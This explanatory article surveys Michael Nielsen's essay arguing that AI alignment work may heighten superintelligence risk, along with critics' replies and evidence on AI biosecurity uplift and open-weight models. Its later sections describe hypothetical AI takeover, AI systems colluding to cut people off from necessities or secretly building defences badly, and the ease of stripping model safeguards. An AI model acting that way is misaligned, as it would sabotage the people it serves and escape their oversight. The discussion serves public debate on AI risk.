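# Michael Nielsen's "ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal": the argument and its reception

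## Nielsen's essay, its argument in outline and how he came to it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that could far outperform an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have long argued over whether building one could end humanity. The best-known worry is that an ASI would pursue its own ends and nobody could stop it. The field of AI alignment grew largely in response. In April 2025 Michael Nielsen, a physicist who spent years on quantum computing and is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, argued that this worry is real but is only one case of a wider danger. That danger, in his view, is the destructive power an ASI would give to whoever wields it, human or machine. He concluded that much alignment work makes the wider danger worse.

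He made the case in *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, the text of a talk, dated 14 April 2025. (Nielsen's own list of his writings has 18 April, but a forum user had already linked to the essay on the 15th.) His friend Andy Matuschak then asked for the best critiques of the argument, and Nielsen tried writing some himself. He added the result on 3 June 2025 as a postscript, in which he answers common objections and gives blunter advice than in the talk. He restated the position more strongly in a later talk, *Which Future?*, which he gave at Astera on 28 January 2026 and published on 17 February.

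Nielsen defines ASI as a system that can rapidly learn to outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already close to the best possible performance. This excludes noughts and crosses and makes poetry a borderline case. The system must also have some capacity to act in the physical world. Nielsen assumes that someone has built such a system, so doubts about whether or how soon language models can reach that level don't affect his argument.

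Nielsen uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction, but also as shorthand for the risk of catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. He groups them because there is no sharp line between the two, since a catastrophe on that scale could set off wars and the collapse of infrastructure. The shorthand can mislead, because a scenario in which a tenth of humanity dies is much weaker evidence for a risk of extinction than for existential risk in the wider sense.

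Technical alignment is work on AI systems themselves to make them do what their users intend and refuse what society judges harmful. One widely used technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it did much to make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. Loss of control, which Nielsen usually calls "rogue ASI", is the scenario in which an ASI pursues its own goals and humans cannot stop it.

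### The argument in four steps

Without its examples and its replies to sceptics, the argument runs like this:

1. Deep understanding of nature is dual use: the same knowledge serves beneficial and destructive ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and to much of modern materials science and molecular biology. It also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen sees no way to have had the benefits without the bombs.
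2. ASI would speed up science and technology, and with them the discovery of destructive technology. It would also lower the expertise and money that such technology demands. Nielsen fears above all that someone will find a "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and easy to make that could end humanity or kill most people. (The idea is a narrower version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis.)
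3. Aligning single systems does not stop this. One company's ASI may refuse to help a terrorist, but armies, rival states and open-source developers will draw the line elsewhere, and removing a model's safeguards is far easier than building them.
4. Alignment work brings the danger nearer. Well-behaved systems please customers, reassure governments and attract investors, so the work hastens the arrival of ASI.

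Nielsen therefore advises people who fear extinction to work mostly on governance, defences and slowing AI down, and to leave alignment to the companies, which will fund it anyway. But a reader can grant that aligned systems would not be enough to keep the world safe and still deny that making them does harm. To justify telling people to leave the field, Nielsen must argue either that the work does harm or that the field already has all the people it needs.

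In the talk, Nielsen rejects two views that some readers attributed to him: that ASI will not go rogue, and that only human misuse matters. In the podcast episode *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?* (2025), he said he was "very concerned" about loss of control but did not think it was the fundamental issue. He also gave five stars on Goodreads to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the loss-of-control case. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nielsen's main objection to the book was that even an ASI under firm control would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst.

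Other readers took him to mean that nobody should align AI at all. In the postscript he answers with the example of a swimmer who hopes to make the Olympic team but has weak arms. The swimmer needs to strengthen them, but will end up swimming worse by training nothing else. Nielsen regards alignment as a subsidiary goal of this sort, and he writes in a footnote that safe ASI does require aligned ASI. He is partly responsible for the misreading, because he says in the same postscript that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He is objecting there to the current effects of alignment research inside companies that are racing one another, not to the goal of making machines behave well.

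### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen framed the talk around the question of why people who know the subject well disagree so sharply about the risk. He opened with quotations from both camps. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it might be sensible to stop developing AI, and Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, called discussion of existential risk "preposterous" and "complete B.S." Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

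Nielsen thinks the two camps disagree because nobody has a tested model of what ASI would do. Both reason from rules of thumb and toy models (simplified pictures that may leave out whatever turns out to matter), and people differ in how much of that kind of reasoning they will accept before they feel convinced. Each camp tends to explain the other by self-interest, saying that the worried want publicity or comfortable jobs at safety charities, or that the sceptics want to get rich. Nielsen finds this too glib, because Hinton could have had tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in company equity, far more than he could earn in speaking fees, and the sceptics presumably want to stay alive more than they want money.

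He compares this with the early science of climate change. Svante Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth. Knut Ångström concluded from laboratory measurements that the gas already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would change little. Both were leading scientists, and they disagreed because they trusted different toy models. Scientists developed satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s, and reached the modern consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen thinks everyone is still at Arrhenius and Ångström's stage in understanding ASI.

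The comparison does show that competent people can disagree in good faith while their models are crude. It doesn't show who is right about ASI, though Nielsen picked a case in which the worried side turned out to be right. He himself mentions the population bomb and the Y2K bug as scares that have made people wary of new ones. He also concedes that climate scientists could keep measuring the atmosphere until the question was settled, whereas an ASI would by definition outthink the people trying to model it. This difference weakens the parallel. Nielsen describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who finds the Vulnerable World Hypothesis extremely unlikely where Nielsen finds it likely. Neither could prove their view, and Nielsen supposed they would find out who was right when ASI arrived.

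*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) had already offered reasons why the evidence stays so thin. Arguing convincingly for the risk would require describing a concrete route to extinction, and publishing that route would add to the danger. A really convincing argument would also move people to act, which would help make it false. And any route that a human can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Nielsen calls these "persuasion paradoxes" and points out that they apply whether the worry is sound or baseless. They explain well enough why the scenarios stay vague, but they also leave a sceptic with very little to check.

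Nielsen adds that the worried camp has made matters worse by talking so much about rogue ASI. People are used to technology that humans ultimately control, and many find it hard to believe that this could change. If they have heard of only one way for ASI to kill everyone, and don't believe in it, they drop the whole subject. His example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is otherwise sympathetic to concern about existential risk but is irritated by the "paperclip" thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. LeCun's assurance that ASI "will be under our control" fits the pattern too. Nielsen cites no survey, and we can't tell from a couple of prominent examples how common the mistake is.

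The talk's conclusion is also in some tension with its opening. Nielsen first sets self-interest aside as an explanation for the disagreement, but in the conclusion he says that betting on AI brings wealth and status and that capital reshapes what people believe. In the postscript he goes further and says that the AI companies "manufacture" the belief that alignment comes first. He may well be right that sincere differences explain most of the disagreement and money some of the rest, but he never says how much each explains.

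### How Nielsen's view changed

Nielsen worked on neural networks long before he advised anyone against working on AI. He wrote his first one as a teenager in the 1980s, and began worrying about existential risk at about the same time, when he was reading Carl Sagan on nuclear war and Eric Drexler on self-replicating nanomachines. From 2011 to 2015 he concentrated on neural networks and wrote a book about them. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credit the book with helping to bring them into the field. In 2015 Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting, after which he stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement.

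Nielsen says his reasons were "certainly not solely" existential risk, which he then considered concerning but probably some way off.

By September 2023 Nielsen expected ASI within three decades and perhaps much sooner. In his notes from that month he described what he called the alignment dilemma. Someone who takes the risk seriously can join in practical alignment work, on the grounds that humanity will learn to build safe systems only by doing it, or stay out, on the grounds that the work hastens an almost certainly bad outcome while improving the odds only a tiny amount. Nielsen said he was "genuinely torn". He was already calling practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist", but he also thought that people make intellectual progress most easily on real systems, where they can test an idea and see it fail. And he disliked that the dilemma set natural allies against each other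 over a guess about the future.

Those notes already contain nearly every premise of the 2025 talk, including dual use, recipes for ruin and the ease of stripping out safeguards. Nielsen's conclusion changed, though he names no new finding that changed it. A shift in framing seems to explain much of the change. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, described the central problem of the century as how civilisation and technology develop together, and treated safety as something a society has to supply. That framing raises the question of who will pay for each kind of safety. Companies will pay for alignment because it serves them, so one more volunteer adds little there and might add a good deal elsewhere. By June 2025 Nielsen was advising people to avoid alignment work in most cases, and told his podcast interviewer that he was "pretty negative" on most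 of it.

He moved in the other direction on open-source AI over the same years. In 2023 he thought that spreading powerful systems more widely would make the problem worse in the long run. In 2025 he said he wanted comparable open systems to exist as long as private companies were building powerful ones, so that outsiders could test them hard without a company's permission.

Nielsen made his strongest statement in 2026, when he wrote that the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI systems "is an oxymoron". He compares the attempt to making matches that are safe for fire. One might briefly succeed with a single guarded product, but the danger lies in what the world is made of. In 2025 he had called alignment "unstable", a weaker claim, since people do sometimes hold unstable things in place. Yet in the same essay he is very unsure what to do. He says he is still tempted to work towards ASI,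 and wonders whether that might be the only way to help bring about a good future.

### Where people discussed the essay

The essay drew a small response, considering that it accuses much of a field of making things worse. A LessWrong user reposted the text there, and it drew about fourteen comments, some of them substantial. One commenter thought Nielsen's position was close to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had given up on alignment in favour of trying to stop the race. Several other comments were about whether the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Nielsen thanks for conversations that improved the piece, agreed with him. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a link post dated 15 April, *ASI existential risk* (Jacobine, 2025), reached a score of 27 and drew three short comments. One commenter there, Sharmake, held that alignment still does more good than harm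 but, for Nielsen's reasons, is no longer the top priority, a middle position that the four steps leave open.

Outside the forums, Steve Randy Waldman responded on the blog Interfluidity on 8 May 2025 with *Alignment is confinement*, which calls the essay "excellent" and adds the worry that a well-aligned ASI would keep humans as pets. On X, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, objected that alignment is still the goal if one ASI ends up strong enough to prevent any rival. Nielsen paraphrased and answered this objection in the postscript, and later thanked Byrnes for comments on *Which Future?*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released a podcast interview with Nielsen on 6 June 2025, three days after the postscript. One hosting site showed about 4,200 plays two months later.

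No scholarly reply seems to have appeared. Most of the objections are in comments a few paragraphs long, and Nielsen's own critique of the essay is still the longest.

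## Dangerous technology as the source of the risk

The first half of Nielsen's argument has three premises: that deep understanding of nature is dual use, that some undiscovered technology may be cheap, devastating and very hard to defend against, and that ASI would find it sooner and put it within reach of people who now lack the skill. If all three hold, a terrorist or an army with an obedient ASI could use that technology, as could an ASI that turns on humanity.

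### Dual use

Nielsen's main example in the 2025 talk was quantum mechanics, while *Which Future?* develops the point with an example from biology. Researchers alter viruses to carry gene therapies or attack tumours, and many hope that AI models will one day design viruses almost from scratch. A therapeutic virus has to get past the patient's immune system without harming the patient, so its designers must learn what controls both immune evasion and harm. Anyone who learns to adjust these properties to improve a treatment can usually also adjust them to make a virus more dangerous.

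Nielsen admits in a footnote that the dials are only a rule of thumb. They don't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a sudden change (the runaway chain reaction) rather than a gradual one. He argues more generally that fundamental knowledge comes before all its applications, so there is no reason to expect only good ones. He thinks logic can't settle whether such knowledge does more good than harm overall, because the answer depends on our particular universe.

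Few sceptics would dispute any of this. But dual use alone does not establish a risk of extinction, since people have lived for centuries with the harmful uses of metalworking and chemistry. Nielsen's argument depends on some harmful uses being both extreme and very hard to stop.

### Two versions of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups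 from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis doesn't require extinction. It also doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, because strong enough policing and global governance could save a vulnerable world. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

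Bostrom's best-known illustration is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and among billions of people, hundreds would be willing to destroy a city. The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make something in a year that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last long. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that involve no easily made weapon. States might gain so much by striking first that they do it, millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, or an experiment might have a danger that nobody noticed.

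Nielsen's recipe for ruin is as cheap and easy as the bomb in the first of these illustrations, but it would kill far more people, such as more than 90 per cent of humanity, or everyone. He credited this idea to Bostrom in the talk, then corrected himself in the postscript, saying that Bostrom's technology might be expensive and difficult. The postscript still misdescribes Bostrom's version as a technology that "inevitably ends humanity", which is far more than Bostrom requires.

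Because of this difference, a good case for Bostrom's hypothesis may give little support to Nielsen's. Nielsen also relies on the wider version without saying so. To the objection that hardly anyone wants to blow up the world, he replies that a great many people want power over others, and that rivals will compete to build ever more dangerous weapons. That is a reasonable worry about governments with large budgets, and it applies even if no cheap recipe exists.

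In 2026 Nielsen revised his approach, saying that asking whether the hypothesis is true or false is "not the best framing" and that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups, at much lower cost.

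Nielsen had been moving towards this view for some time. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) said he had first thought that physics determined whether recipes for ruin exist, and then realised that circumstances matter too. For example, a germ that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune. He also named an opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and suggested a range of positions between the two. A year later he added that the order of inventions matters, since a working missile shield would have a different effect before long-range missiles spread than after. He still allowed for "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop, where the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

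The new question is better because people can do something about how vulnerable the world is. But someone can accept that the world is more vulnerable than it was in 1900 and still doubt that a recipe for ruin can be found, and Nielsen says his main concern about ASI is that one will be.

### Whether a recipe for ruin could exist

Nobody knows of a technology that could wipe out humanity. Nielsen offers several candidates, to explore the possibilities, he says, and not to convince anyone. In the main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design a virus that combines the worst features of several known diseases, and to help release it. Nielsen concedes that such a virus may be impossible, but he calls the chance that it could exist "considerable" because each feature occurs in some known virus.

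The cult is modelled on Aum Shinrikyo, which was founded in Japan in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes, and according to the historian Charles Townshend, the police later found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. Nielsen concludes that ASI might supply the competence that such groups lack. A sceptic could point out that Aum had money, expertise and several years, and still fell far short of causing an apocalypse, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not its only obstacle.

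Mirror bacteria are another candidate. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. Some scientists think they could spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. Nielsen also discusses Ted Taylor, who designed nuclear weapons for the United States. Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he was unwilling to reveal one method of building a bomb because it was so simple. At least two readers of McPhee's book later produced plausible bomb designs.

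Both cases are less one-sided than Nielsen's use of them suggests. Many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a joint warning in *Science* in 2024 and stopped the work before anyone had made such an organism. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built the simple bombs, perhaps because the material for them is scarce and governments guard it. An ASI could remove that obstacle by finding an easy way to make the material, but not by explaining the design to everyone.

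Many people feel that immense destruction simply can't be cheap, since results are usually in rough proportion to effort. Nielsen's counterexample is fire. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause many deaths and millions or even billions of dollars in damage. The National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, put the cost of fire in the United States at about 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2014. That was $273 billion for defence and $55 billion in losses, or about five dollars spent on protection for every dollar lost. (In *Which Future?* Nielsen says that the country spent "more than $300 billion" on fire safety, which seems to include the losses.)

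Fire shows that a tiny input can do great damage and be very expensive to guard against. But fires run out of fuel, and an optimist could use the same figures to argue that a rich society can hold its losses to about 0.3 per cent of GDP. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen imagines a planet where fire would be a recipe for ruin. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary flames, and its sand is magnesium, which burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would have no reason to expect one until they knew enough chemistry to start it. The example shows how a civilisation could be in danger without suspecting it, but it doesn't show that ours is in such danger.

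The most specific objection to this premise came from Sharmake, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who otherwise agreed with much of the essay. Sharmake thinks that outside biotechnology, and maybe nanotechnology, no plausible physical technology could be a recipe for ruin unless physicists are deeply wrong about the laws of nature. Sharmake argues that an aligned ASI would probably let people build on a huge scale in space within a century, and that because nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation spread over such distances could easily contain a disaster. This objection narrows the danger considerably, but it doesn't cover biotechnology, the case Nielsen discusses most, and he says that people are in real trouble if defence proves too difficult "in just one domain". Expansion into space would also come too late to contain disasters in the decades before it.

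Nielsen doesn't claim to have proved that recipes for ruin exist, and admits he is relying on intuition. He suspects that such intuitions come from professional training. He says physicists and chemists have a feel for how much power is hidden in matter that many economists lack, though economists understand scarcity better. He accepts that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument, but says that giving one would mean "conveying an entire culture". Training may well explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Nielsen also reports that biology experts disagree sharply about whether AI will ever design organisms to order.

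### Whether AI lowers the skill needed and speeds up discovery

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners with biology that has dangerous uses. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working, without guidance, on five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading chatbots of the time, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

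Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance easily explains the difference, and so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The group with chatbots did tend to get further before failing.

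The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). About nine in ten participants said the models' safeguards had given them little trouble.

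The two results differ partly because laboratory work takes practised hands, which a chatbot can't provide. Hong and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, among the sources for their view that few people had studied whether good test scores turn into help at the bench. The chatbots had also often given wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the original coding, 56 people in the chatbot group had chosen the right materials for one task. By the new count, only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

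Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The trial's disappointing result for AI is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with today's models, though only another such trial would show how much better beginners would do. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

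*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the usual tests fall short of estimating real-world risk. Reports of actual misuse don't settle the question either. In September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying cases of biological research done with its Claude chatbot, but according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the users were scientists, so the cases are weak evidence about beginners. On balance the evidence supports Nielsen's claim that AI lowers the skill needed, more clearly for desk work than for laboratory work. It doesn't address his greatest fear, which is of something nobody has discovered, because all of it concerns biology that people already know how to do.

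The best evidence that AI can speed up discovery comes from mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 solved several well-known open problems, some of which human experts had failed to solve for decades.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A mathematician needs no materials, and a computer can check many proofs within hours, so a model can quickly try an idea, fail and start again. Someone who wants to know what a new organism or material will do generally has to make it and observe it. Nielsen himself wrote in 2024 that science depends on many facts that people must observe, some over long periods. He expects robots to gather data much faster than people can, and ASI to remove many of today's bottlenecks, but he also expects new ones to appear. No one knows how much delay would remain, and it may differ greatly between, say, designing a virus and building a reactor.

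### Loss of control as a special case

Nielsen calls a rogue ASI taking over the world the most discussed instance of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, and treats the ASI as a kind of recipe for ruin. In the postscript he concedes that this was a simplification, because the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive rather than cheap and easy to make, though he expects the price to fall.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that an AI might kill everyone without any special technology. People might put AI systems in charge of robots much like today's and of more and more infrastructure. If the systems all colluded, they could one day cut people off from basic necessities. The commenter expected Nielsen to reply that the AI is itself the dangerous technology, but thought this would stretch the hypothesis, which is usually about technologies that someone can deploy with few resources.

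Treating loss of control as a case of dangerous technology does stretch Nielsen's version of the idea. Bostrom's accommodates it more easily, since he counts expensive technologies and even ways of organising people. So loss of control is a special case of the wider danger if that danger is too much destructive power in general, but not if it is cheap recipes for destruction. The choice has practical consequences because a world that kept every dangerous weapon out of reach would still be exposed to the takeover the commenter describes, and in that scenario it matters very much whether people can control their machines.

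### Whether defences would keep up

The best objection, in Nielsen's view, is that people will deal with these dangers as they arise, as they usually have. They repaired the damage to the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and limited the spread of nuclear weapons by treaty, and next time they would have ASI to help. Nielsen accepts much of this. He says that for every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame, and he expects the same approach to work well with AI in the short term.

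Nielsen replies that it works only if institutions have time to adapt. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In the 2026 talk he adds the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers were wrong about how one of the ingredients would behave. These stories show that experts can be badly surprised, but they are weaker evidence about institutions, which did adapt to nuclear weapons well enough that no country has used one in war since 1945. Nielsen thinks luck played a large part in that, since on at least two occasions a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

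The same LessWrong commenter argued that people have often seen dangers coming, as they did with mirror life and with the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of before anyone had discovered fission. But Szilard's story isn't very reassuring. According to Bostrom, he tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish, then wrote with Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, whose government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could.

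Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the most detailed case that defence could keep up. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can put air filters and virus detectors in people's buildings.

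He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. This is a little optimistic, because scientists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so measles would still spread at the lower end of his range. He doesn't promise that these defences would stop an attack completely, but he thinks a good chance of the attack even partly failing would deter an AI from attempting it.

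Buterin's conditions are that the leading AI does not control everyone's local defences, cannot hack them all, and does not talk people out of defending themselves. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that the world would meet them. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario. But he expects power to have become too concentrated by then, and fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. In the comments, Abram Demski adds that people would get their defences from the same AIs that were planning the attack, and that these AIs could deliberately make the defences badly. Tom Davidson thinks six months matters less than Kokotajlo supposes, since an attacker would also need years to build physical infrastructure.

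Most of that exchange is about one AI that has pulled ahead of the rest, whereas Nielsen worries at least as much about dangerous technology held by many people. He doubts defence will work because it depends on whole societies acting together, and societies change their institutions far more slowly than a laboratory can find a new threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's post, made a similar point about hopes for defensive AI in general, asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were already encouraging. Buterin concedes that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in the world as it is. They become realistic if AI speeds up defence as much as attack and the AIs doing the defensive work are loyal to the people they protect.

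## Why one aligned system would not protect the world

Nielsen thinks that even if one company built an aligned ASI that refused to help anyone commit mass murder, the world would still be in danger, because other people would soon build systems that do help. He calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation", meaning that it won't last even if someone achieves it. In a footnote, he applies a similar test to political systems, writing that a political order is bad if it has to work perfectly to avoid terrible results.

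### Why others would draw the line elsewhere

Nielsen argues that unrestricted systems will always be far easier to build than aligned ones. A developer who wants a system to understand reality as deeply as possible has a clear target, because experiments show whether the system is right. Making the system refuse dangerous requests is extra work, and the developer must first decide which requests are dangerous, which people disagree about and change their minds about.

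Nielsen expects several groups to want fewer restrictions. Armies are unlikely to accept a system that withholds useful knowledge, and many open-source developers dislike hiding truths from anyone. Elon Musk has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe. His chatbot, Grok, has safety training, but Nielsen notes that its developers tuned it differently from OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots.

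Alignment covers both control and refusals, and this argument applies only to refusals. Disagreement about what is harmful makes refusals unstable, but it gives much less reason to think that builders will neglect control. An army, for example, may not want its ASI to refuse orders, but it has every reason to want an ASI that obeys. This is little comfort if the main worry is misuse, because a terrorist would want an obedient system without refusals. Some refusals are also much less disputed than others. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help start a pandemic, though people developing vaccines may need some of the same knowledge.

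Nielsen also argued in 2023 that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, and that ideas spread. If one careful company learned to build a perfectly safe ASI, others could use what it had learned to build less safe ones, either through incompetence or because, like Vladimir Putin in his example, they meant something different by "safe". Scarce material limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but AI keeps getting cheaper. By 2023, small open-source groups with modest budgets could build models that outperformed GPT-3, which had taken a large team and a lot of money only a few years earlier.

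Nielsen compared elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that turns deadly if the cook gets any of them wrong by more than 1 per cent. One cook might manage it, but he thinks humanity is about to live on such soup from many kitchens. The comparison assumes that alignment has almost no margin for error. Nobody has shown this, and engineers usually try to design things that survive small mistakes.

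Finally, once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and run the model, and people can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

### How quickly capabilities spread

One company's restraint matters little only if others can catch up with it. So far, they have caught up within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose weights are public, took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap in general capability at four months in May 2026 and the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October.

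*How far behind are open models?* pooled results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that public test questions sometimes end up in training data.

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected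 networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

GLM-5.2 also shows that developers can set different limits on what a model will do from the start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the model, without anyone removing safeguards, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received.

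Its successor, GLM-5.3, can turn published security fixes into working attacks on users who have not yet received the fixes. Epoch AI found that it could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries including the UK, have warned that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

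But a lead of even a few months helps defenders. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It also notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get basic security right and to use AI in their defence. To that extent, well-behaved systems do protect people from badly behaved ones. Computer security is a favourable case, though, because a software fix can reach millions of machines in days, while immunising that many people against a new disease takes much longer.

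Developers can also try to make the safeguards in open models harder to undo, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes, by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The model was extremely poor at generating viruses that infect people. Nielsen doesn't regard this as a serious approach to safety. He thinks others could almost certainly undo the protection, and he points out that gene-therapy companies would have good commercial reasons to do so. Evo 2's developers also warned that later training might get round it.

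AISI is a little more hopeful. It says that no current method guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially together. Even an imperfect safeguard would leave fewer people able to misuse a model. That would help against ordinary criminals, but it might not be enough if a single misuse could kill most of humanity.

### Nielsen's support for open source

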